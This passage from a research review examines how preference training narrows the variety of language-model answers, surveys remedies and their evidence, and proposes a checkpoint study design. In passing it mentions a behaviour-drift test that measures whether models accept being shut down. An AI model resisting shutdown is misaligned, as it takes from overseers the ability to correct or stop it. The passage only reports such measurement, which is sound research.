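Several methods come close to restoring variety without making a model less compliant or its answers worse. In the clearest test, a small open model trained with one of these methods kept to a required format 99.8% of the time, as reliably as the same model after ordinary preference training, and its answers were about six times as varied. At least part of the loss of variety therefore comes from how developers train models, rather than from following instructions. However, most of these studies measured quality without testing compliance separately, and nearly all the training experiments used small open models.

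### Raising the temperature

Temperature is the simplest setting to change. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the next word in a story has a 90% chance of being "storm" and a 10% chance of being "gull". At a temperature of 2, the software takes square roots, and the probabilities become 75% and 25% after rescaling. At 0.5, it squares the probabilities, and "storm" rises to about 99%.

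The same rule also raises the probability of nonsensical tokens. Suppose one sensible token has a probability of 99.9%, and 1,000 nonsensical ones share the remaining 0.1% equally. The nonsensical tokens' combined probability rises to about 9% at a temperature of 1.5 and to 50% at 2. If every step were like this, a 300-token story would contain about 27 nonsensical tokens at 1.5, and each would become part of the text the model continues.

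Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with DPO and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. The model often named the doctor Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, the stories varied more but contained many non-words. One still began with Dr. Amelia, then broke down into fragments of computer code.

A high temperature can reduce the variety of good stories even when a model chooses only from its most likely tokens. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, with this restriction at a temperature of 3. They scored the variety of its stories, counting only those with at least 95% of the usual quality. The score was 5.25 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 3, it fell to 3.07 when the model chose from ten tokens and to 0.44 when it chose from 20. On everyday chat requests, the same settings raised the score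 from 2.41 to about 3.4, so a high temperature can help somewhat with short answers.

Even when the text stays readable, a higher temperature may change only the wording. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) makes this point about the approaches a model takes to a problem. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that answers to open-ended prompts remained similar in meaning at high temperatures, which they attributed partly to the fixed markers that chat software places around each turn of a conversation. Two teams found different effects of temperature on GPT-4's word-association scores. Users can't change the temperature of some newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, while the model is reasoning.

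### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who traced mode collapse to raters' preference for typical text, proposed verbalized sampling, a remedy that needs only a prompt. The user asks the model for, say, five stories and a probability for each, and tells it to sample at random from all possible answers or only from those with probabilities below 0.10.

They argued that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to whatever it is asked for. If asked for one joke, it gives the most typical joke. If asked for five, it gives a typical list, whose jokes differ from one another. If also asked for probabilities, it should give a response that resembles the spread of answers in the pretraining data. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the average over ten trials closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of web text.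 When asked directly for a state, the model kept answering California and Texas.

The method worked on several models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. In creative writing, it made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct prompting did, and human ratings rose by 25.7%. Larger models such as GPT-4.1 gained more than smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues also found no loss of factual accuracy or safety, but these tests don't show whether each story still followed detailed instructions. Quality dropped when they requested too many answers in one call.

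Asking the model for probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all possible answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request scored 92.8% for coverage and verbalized sampling 87.2%. For a small Llama model, the plain request scored 92.4% and verbalized sampling 93.8%. Geng and colleagues also found that a plain request for a list often did better than verbalized sampling, once they had tuned the list's length.

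Requesting many answers together can produce much more variety than requesting them one at a time. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 separate requests for one travel destination produced two different places, while a single request for destinations with probabilities produced 35.

Asking for "something unusual" is less reliable. A prompt for an unusual lighthouse story is still a request for a single answer, so by Zhang and colleagues' reasoning a narrowed model will tend to give its most typical unusual story. Ten users who each ask for one may all get the gull. Asking for a random choice has a similar weakness. When Geng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 list options and then pick one at random, it chose those near the middle of the list more often.

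### Variety from following instructions

Geng and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the random choice to a separate program. Their method, Gacha Decoding, first has the model list the decisions that shape an answer. For a lighthouse story, these might be the setting, the narrator and the ending. The model then lists several options for the first decision, and a random number generator picks one. The model lists options for the next decision based on that choice, and so on. Finally, it writes a story that follows the plan.

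In this process, the model follows instructions to list distinct options and keep to the plan. The method works even at a temperature of zero, because the outside program can supply all the randomness. With 256 answers per prompt, it raised Opus 4.8's variety score on chat requests to 7.1 times that of direct prompting, again counting only answers of nearly the usual quality. The score roughly halved when the model made the random choices itself.

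The most important result on the supposed trade-off comes from five open Qwen 3.5 models of different sizes. Geng and colleagues compared each model's variety with its score on IFBench, a test of instruction-following. With direct prompting, the models that followed instructions better gave less varied answers than the others to chat and image requests. With Gacha Decoding, they gave more varied answers than the others to chat, image and story requests. The better instruction-followers were mostly the larger models, so other abilities may have contributed, but a model's compliance can still help a user get varied answers.

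Gacha doesn't undo the narrowing inside the model. A user who types "write a lighthouse story" will still get the usual rescue story, and each Gacha answer takes several extra steps to produce. The tests didn't include any GPT-4 version, but the procedure doesn't need access to a model's weights, so users could try it on GPT-4.1 while that model remains available.

### Training on rare good answers

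Other methods change the model, so that a plain request gets more varied answers. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, kept DPO's loss (the quantity that training tries to minimize) but changed which pairs of answers it learns from. Their method, DivPO, builds each pair as follows:

1. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
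2. The software puts answers with scores near the top into one group and those near the bottom into another.
3. It takes the rarest answer from the good group as the preferred one, and the most common answer from the poor group as the rejected one.

Ordinary DPO might select the highest-scoring rescue story as the preferred example. If the gull's story scores almost as well, DivPO selects it instead because it is rarer, and might reject a clumsy rescue story of a kind the model often writes. A setting called ρ determines how far below the top score an answer can be and still count as good. DivPO can measure rarity using the model's own probabilities, word frequencies or another language model.

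Lanchantin and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. In one task, they prompted each model 10,000 times for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in JSON, a strict data format. A program checked the format, so the test measures compliance as well as variety. For each of the three details, the researchers divided the number of different values by the number of valid answers. The table shows the average of the three results.

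| Model | Different values per valid answer | Answers in valid format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before further training | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| After SFT | 17.4% | 99.6% |
| After DPO on fresh answers | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| After DivPO on fresh answers | 54.1% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 1.2% | 100% |

"Fresh answers" means that the model kept writing new answers to learn from during training. SFT and DPO followed the familiar pattern of raising compliance and reducing variety. DivPO raised both, and the reward model's average quality score stayed at 0.141. GPT-4o followed the format perfectly, but the 10,000 people it invented had only about 255 different first names, 74 cities and 38 occupations.

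This is the best evidence that compliance and variety can rise together, but the instruction was simple and the model was trained on only this one prompt. Requiring a valid format also barely limits which name or city the model can choose, whereas asking for "a story in the style of Whitman" limits nearly every line.

In a second task, the models had to list exactly five words for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more varied than DPO's but scored 6.4% lower on quality. Lists with the wrong number of words scored zero, so the quality score partly reflects compliance. The original Llama model then wrote full stories from the lists. The stories based on DivPO's lists used 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's and scored about 2% lower on quality.

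In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) calculated how much each training story differed from the others for the same prompt and included this "deviation" in the loss. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, describes this as reweighting the training objective to favour unique answers. For example, if nine good stories about a lighthouse involve a rescue and one is about a gull, the gull story counts for more than it would in ordinary DPO.

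Texts produced with Midjourney's new training method were 23% more varied, while a quality score based on Reddit fell by 5%, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*. Given the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You're king now," GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous new rulers, while a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with the new method also wrote about bear princes and an underwater world. These two models differ in their base model as well as their training, and neither score measures compliance separately.

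Short answers can look more varied than long ones, so *Diverse, not Short* describes a way to choose preference pairs of similar length. Training on only 3,000 of these pairs made answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 2 models more varied on four creative tasks, including the word-association and alternative-uses tests. Quality fell slightly on some tasks and rose on others.

### Changing the penalty

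Soft Preference Learning, from Slocum and colleagues, changes the KL penalty instead of the data. The penalty's two components normally share the weight β, and this method gives each its own:

J(π) = E[r(y)] + α·H(π) − β·H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability across answers. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is higher when the model often gives answers that were rare in the reference model. If α equals β, the objective is the same as in ordinary RLHF.

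In the earlier example, where 60% of raters preferred the rescue to the gull's story, the best model wrote the rescue 98% of the time at β = 0.1. Raising only α to 0.2 lowers this to 88%, and raising it to 1 would lower it to 60%, the same as the raters' split.

The ratio α/β works like a temperature applied to whole answers. A higher ratio brings the probabilities of complete stories closer together but preserves their order, so a garbled story never overtakes a fluent one that was originally more likely. Ordinary temperature adjusts probabilities one token at a time, so it can change the order of complete stories.

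Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on human comparisons of chatbot answers and generated 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three measures of variety with each of three measures of quality. On all nine pairs, their method balanced variety and quality at least as well as DPO with a raised temperature, and on six it also beat DPO with sampling rules that exclude unlikely tokens. Quality still fell as α rose, though the answers never became mostly nonsense.

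In a separate test on multiple-choice questions, a higher α reduced the overconfidence that DPO had caused, while accuracy stayed similar. The similar damage to GPT-4's calibration may therefore have been avoidable too. The main chat tests used win rates, reward scores and closeness to the reference model, none of which measures compliance separately.

### Rewarding quality and variety together

RLHF's usual reward does not measure variety. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Darling, a method that adds variety to the reward. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, and a classifier identifies which of them say essentially the same thing. Each answer gets a variety score equal to the share of the other answers that differ from it. Darling multiplies this by the answer's quality score to get the reward.

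Suppose a model writes eight lighthouse stories, of which six are rescues, one is a ghost story and one is a letter home. Each rescue differs from two of the other seven stories, so its variety score is 2/7. The ghost story differs from all seven, so it scores 1. The reward is quality multiplied by variety. If a rescue has a quality of 1.0 and the ghost story 0.8, their rewards are about 0.29 and 0.8, and training makes the ghost story more likely. As ghost stories become common, their variety score falls and this advantage disappears.

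Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real users. They counted distinct answers with NoveltyBench and measured quality with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4o compared the models' answers with those of a reference model.

| Model | Further training | Distinct answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Quality reward only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
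| Llama 3.1 8B | Quality × variety | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Quality reward only | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Quality × variety | 4.26 | 80.4% |

Training with the quality reward alone reduced the smaller model's variety by more than half. The combined reward prevented this loss and also produced better answers, perhaps because the model tried more approaches during training. On a set of difficult requests, however, the smaller model scored slightly lower with the combined reward than with the quality reward alone (31.1% against 33.9%), a difference within the margin of error.

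A model can become less compliant without its win rate showing it, as one published example suggests. A user asked for a single shop that sells leather wallets and added that there was no need to explain the thought process. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with Darling, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a long explanation. The suggestions were more varied, but the explanations ignored part of the instruction. The main results don't include a test such as IFEval that would show how often this happened.

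The definition of variety also matters. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual word sequences instead of different meanings, models solving mathematics problems sometimes switched languages or added comments about how hard the problem was. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) also combines quality with variety in meaning, but uses a different mathematical measure of it.

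*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) adds a novelty bonus to RLHF. A small network predicts how the model's internal representation of the text will change with each new token. If the token wasn't the model's most probable one, the bonus grows with the prediction error. The bonus shrinks as the network learns to predict similar text.

On summaries of Reddit posts, the bonus raised the variety of Gemma 2B's wording from 0.213 to 0.284, and the reward model's score rose slightly. But the SFT model's variety was 0.404, so the method recovered only 37% of the variety that RLHF had removed. For Gemma 7B, it recovered about 8%. The quality score came from the same reward model that guided the training, so it is weaker evidence than a score from an independent judge.

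### Keeping the variety of pretraining

If narrow example answers cause much of the loss of variety, changes to preference training come too late. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts with pretraining. The researchers put short tags before each passage to describe its topic, location, characters and so on. The example answers used in SFT also had tags, but the researchers excluded the tags from the training loss. The model thus learned to answer from a given set of tags without learning to prefer the examples' topics and settings. When it receives a prompt, it first writes its own tags, such as "LOCATION:Baghdad", and then a matching story.

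The team trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters from scratch. They measured story variety as entropy across features such as genre, location and main character. For the largest model, entropy was 8.56 before SFT, 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.30 after SFT with the tags, so the method prevented about 85% of the loss. Average accuracy on nine knowledge and reasoning tests was 62.3% with the tags and 62.4% without them. Those tests hardly measure compliance, and the experiment didn't include any preference training.

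A developer couldn't easily apply this method to a finished model, because most of the benefit disappeared when Springer and colleagues used tags only during SFT. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) proposes an alternative that requires less compute, restoring selected layers of a trained model to their state before post-training. On open-ended questions, this increased variety while keeping most answers valid, and it still helped when the researchers also used verbalized sampling.

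*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes a drawback of going back to the base model. After further training on creative writing, the base model still lacked the finished version's ability to follow instructions. To restore this ability, the researchers calculated the difference between the finished model's weights and the base model's, and added back an adjustable share of it. Their need for this step shows that more varied writing data alone doesn't produce a model that does what users ask.

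### Gaps in the evidence

Models that score higher on variety may still write stories that are alike in ways the scores don't measure. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined how stories open and how their emotions rise and fall, and found that both became less varied even in models trained with methods meant to preserve variety. For example, ten lighthouse stories could have different settings and narrators but all begin with the weather and end hopefully.

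Among these training experiments, only DivPO's main results include compliance with an instruction that a program can check. The results for Soft Preference Learning, Darling, the novelty bonus and the tags show that variety can rise without much loss of general quality or accuracy, but they don't show whether the models still obeyed word limits, exclusions or several instructions at once.

Researchers at Meta, Apple, Baidu and Midjourney worked on some of these methods, but none of the papers names an assistant that a company trained with one of them and released. OpenAI hasn't said whether it rewarded variety in any version of GPT-4.

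## How to measure the trade-off between feedback rounds

Researchers could test whether each round of human feedback trades variety for compliance by training one base model through several rounds, saving a checkpoint after each, and giving every checkpoint the same prompts. They would then count the different compliant answers from each checkpoint. Outsiders can't do this with GPT-4 because they only have access to finished versions, but they could do it with an open model.

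Meta has come closest to such a study. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive RLHF versions of one chat model, V1 to V5, trained as new batches of human comparisons arrived. For several versions, Meta plotted how similar the answers were in wording. The test used only 20 prompts and did not measure compliance or originality.

Meta also noticed that V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines, although the model was improving overall. V3 had learned only from answers written by V2. For later rounds, Meta added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data and reported that this solved the problem, but it gave no figures for the loss or the recovery. The case shows that a later round can make a model worse at one kind of writing because of the answers the developer trains it on, even if the raters' tastes haven't changed.

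### Checkpoints and controls

The study would start from a single SFT model and put it through, say, four rounds of RLHF, each with new human comparisons and the same β. Replacing the raters with a language model, as Wolf and colleagues did, would be cheaper, but the comparisons would then reflect the model's preferences instead of people's taste for familiar text.

Two control models would start from the same SFT model. The first would get more SFT instead of RLHF, with about as much training as the main model. If its variety fell as far as the main model's, the cause would be further training in general. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used the same reasoning. It compared models fine-tuned on harmful medical advice with models fine-tuned on correct medical advice, because any fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour.

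This control requires example answers that were not selected using a reward model. Up to V4, Meta did RLHF by generating many answers to each prompt, picking the one with the highest reward score and fine-tuning the model on it. The training step was the same as in SFT, but the raters' preferences determined which answers were used.

The second control would go through the same four rounds with a stronger KL penalty, for example five times the β. If it became equally compliant but stayed more varied, the main model's loss of variety would come from its weaker penalty, and a developer could avoid that loss by raising β. The result is hard to predict, because Kirk and colleagues found that a larger β reduced variety in their summarization experiment.

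The researchers should also train each model twice with different random seeds, to see how much the results vary between runs. They would have to decide whether each round uses the previous model or the original SFT model as its reference. In theory, losses build up only when the reference is the previous model, so a larger study would test both.

Every checkpoint would answer the same prompts, such as "Write a lighthouse story of 150 to 200 words in exactly three paragraphs, with no dialogue." A program can check these conditions, as in IFEval. Some prompts should also include tighter conditions that only a reader can judge, such as "in the style of Walt Whitman". Fifty separate answers to each of 100 prompts would be enough to measure variety among answers to the same prompt.

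### Counting variety among compliant answers

Suppose versions A and B each answer a prompt ten times. A's answers contain ten different ideas, but only six of the answers comply with the prompt. B's answers all comply, but they contain only four different ideas. A leads ten to four if we count the different ideas in all answers, and six to four if we count only those in compliant answers. If only three of A's answers had complied, A would still lead on the first count, but B would lead four to three on the second.

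The count should exclude answers that don't follow the instructions, because there are many ways to get a task wrong, and someone who wants a lighthouse story has no use for a homework list or a marking scheme.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, used this kind of count and got a different ranking of training methods. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and collected 32 programs for each. A program was valid if it ran without errors and produced an output for every test input. Two programs counted as the same if all their outputs matched. The score was

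number of different valid programs / number of programs generated

The usual embedding measure made the base models look most varied and the preference-trained models least varied. On the new score, the preference-trained models beat the base models and, on the whole, the SFT models. Among valid programs alone, however, the preference-trained models repeated themselves more than the SFT models did. They still scored higher because many more of their programs were valid.

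The study should therefore report the number of different compliant answers per ten attempts, which measures what a user gets. To show whether the model's range of ideas has narrowed, it should also count the different ideas in an equal number of compliant answers from each version. The samples must be the same size because each additional answer is more likely to repeat an earlier one.

Suppose B's four ideas appear three, three, two and two times. Six of its answers picked at random would contain 3.7 different ideas on average, compared with six in A's six compliant answers. If only three of A's answers complied, they would contain three ideas, compared with an average of 2.5 in three of B's answers picked at random. B would then be more useful per attempt, although A's compliant answers would still be more varied.

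Shypula and colleagues tested 100 creative writing prompts and again found an advantage for preference-trained models. That result is weaker because GPT-4.1 mini rated both the quality and the similarity of the stories. Their validity test for programs also doesn't measure compliance, since a program can run without errors and still fail to do part of what was requested.

### What the text measures count

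A program can find repeated one-word answers by exact matching. Judging whether two stories contain the same idea takes a person, but researchers often use automatic measures instead, and the common ones count different things.

| Measure | What it counts | Effect of length | Effect of formatting and wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | Different word sequences as a share of all word sequences | Longer answers reuse common words, so they look less varied | Repeated headings lower the score; synonyms raise it even if the plot is the same |
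| Self-BLEU | Overlap in word sequences between each answer and the others; higher means more alike | Small | A shared title or opening makes answers look more alike; paraphrasing hides a shared plot |
| Embedding distance | Average distance in meaning between pairs of answers | Differences can blur when a long text becomes a single vector | A shared layout and tone can make different plots look similar |
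| Entropy of whole answers | How widely the model spreads its probability over complete answers | Each extra token can add entropy | Free choice between synonyms or headings counts as variety |
| Entropy per token | The average spread at each token | Smaller, but the average can still change as an answer goes on | Predictable formatting lowers it; interchangeable words raise it |

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) shows how much text length can affect diversity scores. News articles averaging 452 words scored 2.64 out of a possible 4 for distinct n-grams. The first three sentences of the same articles, averaging 76 words, scored 3.04. Preference-trained models often write longer answers, so this measure could show a loss of variety when only the length had changed.

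Researchers can control for length by cutting every answer to the length of the shortest, but they must recalculate all the scores whenever they add a model with shorter answers. *Diverse, not Short* instead ranks each answer against others of the same length. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* controls length during training by adding a length penalty to the reward. That would be a poor choice here because it would change the feedback under study. It is simpler to ask for 150 to 200 words in the prompt and treat any other length as non-compliance.

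Measuring entropy also requires the model's token probabilities, which outsiders often can't get in full for a commercial model. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) found that fine-tuning generally reduced entropy. But after controlling for length, the correlation between entropy per token and variety in meaning was nearly three times as strong in fine-tuned models as in base models. A fall in entropy from the base model to a later checkpoint therefore doesn't show how many ideas the model has lost.

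Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, proposed a measure that needs only the answers and an open base model to read them. The base model reads the answers one after another. If the earlier answers make the last one easy to predict, the set is repetitive. Random characters would also be hard to predict, so the researchers multiply this surprise by a coherence score, which is low for implausible text:

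D = C × aₙ

Here aₙ is the surprise per byte of the last answer, averaged over many orderings, and C is the coherence score. On one collection of human-written answers, the measure separated varied sets from repetitive ones with 84.6% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for the best existing measure, which used sentence embeddings. The new measure's value also fell at every training stage of OLMo 2, from the base model through SFT and DPO to reinforcement learning.

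The correction for noise works only partly. With Qwen2.5-3B as the reader, pure noise scored 0.05, but a set of scrambled texts scored 0.29, higher than the 0.19 for a coherent set with several ideas. Removing non-compliant answers first would also help here.

*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) points out that there has been little research on how well these kinds of measure agree. Two of them may also share a flaw if they use the same embeddings. Karouzos and colleagues warned that their Vendi score and distance measure did, so agreement between the two wasn't independent confirmation.

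The best main measure for this study is the number of different ideas, counted by people or by a classifier that people have checked. The rule from *NoveltyBench* would work here: two answers count as different if a user would benefit from seeing both. A related measure, semantic entropy, also accounts for how evenly the answers are spread across the ideas. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), the correlation between semantic entropy and measures of wording varied between datasets, so those measures, though easier to compute, can't simply replace it. Self-BLEU and embedding distance would be useful secondary measures, reported alongside average length.

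### Blind ratings of originality

Originality needs its own measure. Surprisal against other models' answers works for single words, but for stories the study needs human readers.

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) tested whether software could replace human raters. They collected 100 short stories by people and 100 by five language models, then had human readers and a language model rate them with authorship hidden. The human readers gave the two groups almost the same average for originality, 3.13 for the human stories and 3.18 for the models' stories. The judging model gave the human stories an average of 4.68 and gave every model-written story 5, the top score.

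A judge that gives all model-written stories the same score can't distinguish between checkpoints. The automatic measures did little better. Most of their correlations with the readers' ratings were between −0.2 and 0.2, and the Creativity Index, a measure designed for this purpose, correlated at only 0.07 with rated creativity.

Readers in the proposed study should see the stories in random order, with no version names. The researchers should remove bold titles and other formatting that the prompt didn't ask for, because readers might learn to recognize a checkpoint by its layout. Each reader should get only one story per prompt. Someone who has just read nine rescue stories will probably rate the tenth as less original, and the rating would then partly measure how varied the stories are.

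Readers should rate originality and quality separately, since people tend to confuse how varied a set of texts is with how good it is, and may confuse originality with quality too. Several readers should rate each story, because readers often disagree. When Meta had three people compare the helpfulness of answers from different chat models, their agreement was between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was lowest for models of similar quality, and checkpoints one round apart will often be similar in quality.

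### Comparing curves instead of single settings

Comparing checkpoints at a single temperature can make a change in the best temperature look like a loss of creativity. Preference training often makes a model's probabilities more concentrated, so a temperature of 1 may have the same effect on a later checkpoint as 0.7 had on an earlier one. *Llama 2* reports that the best temperature changed as RLHF training went on. When Meta generated 10 to 100 answers and kept the one with the highest reward, the best temperature for the RLHF model was 1.2 to 1.3.

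Researchers should test every checkpoint at several temperatures and plot compliance on the horizontal axis and variety on the vertical axis. Each temperature gives one point, and the points for one checkpoint form a curve. In the invented example below, each cell shows the share of compliant answers, followed by the number of different ideas in ten compliant answers.

| Checkpoint | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.5 |
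|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 80%, 3 ideas | 70%, 5 ideas | 45%, 7 ideas |
| Round 3, if only the scale has shifted | 90%, 2 ideas | 80%, 3 ideas | 70%, 5 ideas |
| Round 3, if variety is lost | 90%, 1.5 ideas | 80%, 2 ideas | 70%, 3 ideas |

In both possible outcomes, round 3 follows instructions better than round 1 but gives fewer ideas when both run at a temperature of 1. In the first case, raising round 3's temperature to 1.5 gives the same compliance and number of ideas as round 1 at 1.0. The two checkpoints are therefore on the same trade-off curve, and a user can recover the old balance by changing the temperature. In the second case, round 3 gives fewer ideas than round 1 at the same level of compliance, and raising the temperature doesn't close the gap.

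If the curves cross, the better checkpoint depends on how much compliance the user needs. The curves can only be compared where they cover the same range. In the example, no setting in round 1 reached 90% compliance, so the rounds can't be compared at that level.

Meta's test of 10 creative and 10 factual prompts is a partial precedent. Meta generated 25 answers per prompt at 15 temperatures, from 0.1 to 1.5, and used self-BLEU to measure how much the wording varied. On creative prompts, raising the temperature still made the wording more varied across the RLHF versions, much as it did for the SFT model. On factual prompts, its effect shrank over successive RLHF versions, and the later ones kept giving the same answer. This suggests that feedback narrows some kinds of answer more than others. But self-BLEU measures only wording, so the creative answers may still have shared ideas.

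Some services accept a temperature setting but ignore it. Researchers can check by sending "Pick a word" 50 times at a low temperature and 50 times at a high one. If the spread of answers is the same, they can't draw a curve for that model and should report a single point.

### Noise floors

Two sets of answers from the same model will differ by chance. The size of this difference is the noise floor, and a smaller difference between two checkpoints is no evidence of change. In October 2026, Kaplan used this idea to build a test for changes in models' behaviour, covering traits such as whether a model accepts being shut down.

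Kaplan had 40 models and variants answer every question twice. The models didn't change between the two samples, so any difference was noise. On questions about self-interest, that difference was typically about 3 percentage points. Scores for one unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers and little from the model that scored them, so asking more questions would improve precision more than using a better scoring model.

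The smallest change that a test will detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. For the lighthouse study, suppose the change in the number of different compliant answers per ten attempts has a standard deviation of 2 across prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 2/√100, or 0.2, so the study would reliably detect a change of 0.56 answers. Halving that to 0.28 would take 400 prompts. Extra answers to the same prompts would help less, because the effect of training differs from prompt to prompt.

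Kaplan's noise floor of 3 points applies to yes-or-no judgments of two small open models, so it can't be used for variety in stories, though the same procedure would work. The researchers would split each checkpoint's 50 answers into two halves and measure how much the halves differ in variety, then compare checkpoints prompt by prompt using samples of the same size. If they found no change, they should state how large a change they could have missed.

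Chen and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they compared the March and June 2023 snapshots. As Kaplan notes, they reported that the same version gave a different answer in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases when asked again. The near-total loss of correctly formatted answers they found in June is far too large to be explained by this variation, but the variation might explain a difference of a point or two on their simpler editing tasks.

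### Snapshots that change or disappear

Checking whether a supposedly fixed snapshot has stayed the same also requires a noise floor. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu Zewen (2026) reported that gpt-4o-2024-08-06 behaved differently in June 2026 than in May. A DeepSeek model answered questions using various prompting strategies, GPT-4o judged the answers, and software then made the winning strategies more likely. Liu measured how strongly practice on one kind of task affected the strategies chosen for another. The effect averaged 1.18 across eight runs in May (anything above 0.5 counted as strong) and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June.

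The evidence doesn't establish Liu's conclusion that a silent update was the only plausible explanation. Both sets of runs went through a reseller instead of OpenAI's own API. When Liu repeated the test through a different service on 27 June, the strong effect returned, although a lasting change to OpenAI's snapshot should have affected both services. Eight results of exactly zero could also mean that the reseller supplied another model or that the software couldn't read the replies, and Liu discarded a separate GPT-4o result of zero as a data error.

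A provider can also alter a model's behavior without changing its weights. *Silent Updates* (2026) gives the examples of undisclosed changes to a safety classifier or to the rules that route requests. Researchers can guard against this by using the developer's own API, alternating between versions within the same session, and repeating a small set of prompts at the start, middle and end of data collection. If the repeated answers differ by more than the noise floor, the comparison is unreliable.

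Retiring a model can interrupt a study. OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview in May 2026, during the experiments for *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026), which tested whether models would guess a speaker's age. The old model had refused to say whether the speaker was over 13 in 94% of attempts. On the same clips, its replacement refused in all 924 attempts. The researchers couldn't confirm that the audio had reached the new model, so they couldn't treat the second half of the data as a continuation of the first.

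Some versions never had a fixed snapshot. In March 2025, OpenAI said it planned to bring the latest ChatGPT improvements to a dated snapshot of GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that no such snapshot had appeared and the most recent was still from November 2024. Researchers can therefore no longer test the March 2025 version, which OpenAI described as more creative.

### What outsiders can do and what only OpenAI could release

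Researchers can still reanalyse answers collected from the retired versions. For example, anyone with the word-association lists that Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues collected from the 2023 snapshots could calculate how often two lists from the same snapshot share a word. Splitting each set in half and comparing the halves would show how much this rate varies by chance. Chen and colleagues' answers are less suitable because they were generated at a temperature of 0.1, which suppresses most variety. Researchers can also give archived stories to blind readers, or use an open base model to apply the measure that Khoriaty and colleagues proposed.

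Researchers can collect new answers only from GPT-4.1 and the two GPT-4o snapshots that remain available. Collecting 50 answers to each of 100 prompts at five temperatures would produce 75,000 answers across the three models. Researchers should publish the raw text with the date, service and settings, so that others can apply better measures after the models are withdrawn. The curves would show whether the versions differ in compliance and variety, but not whether feedback training caused the difference.

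Only OpenAI could settle that question for GPT-4. Without releasing any weights, it could run a public set of prompts through the base model, the SFT model and the checkpoint from each feedback round, and publish the answers. It would also need to state which model each round started from, which served as the reference, what β was, and how the reward signals changed. It should tie the results to an exact model name that never refers to anything else, which *Silent Updates* calls snapshot binding. OpenAI would also have to train the two control models from the same starting point, because a difference between saved checkpoints could otherwise come from longer training of any kind.
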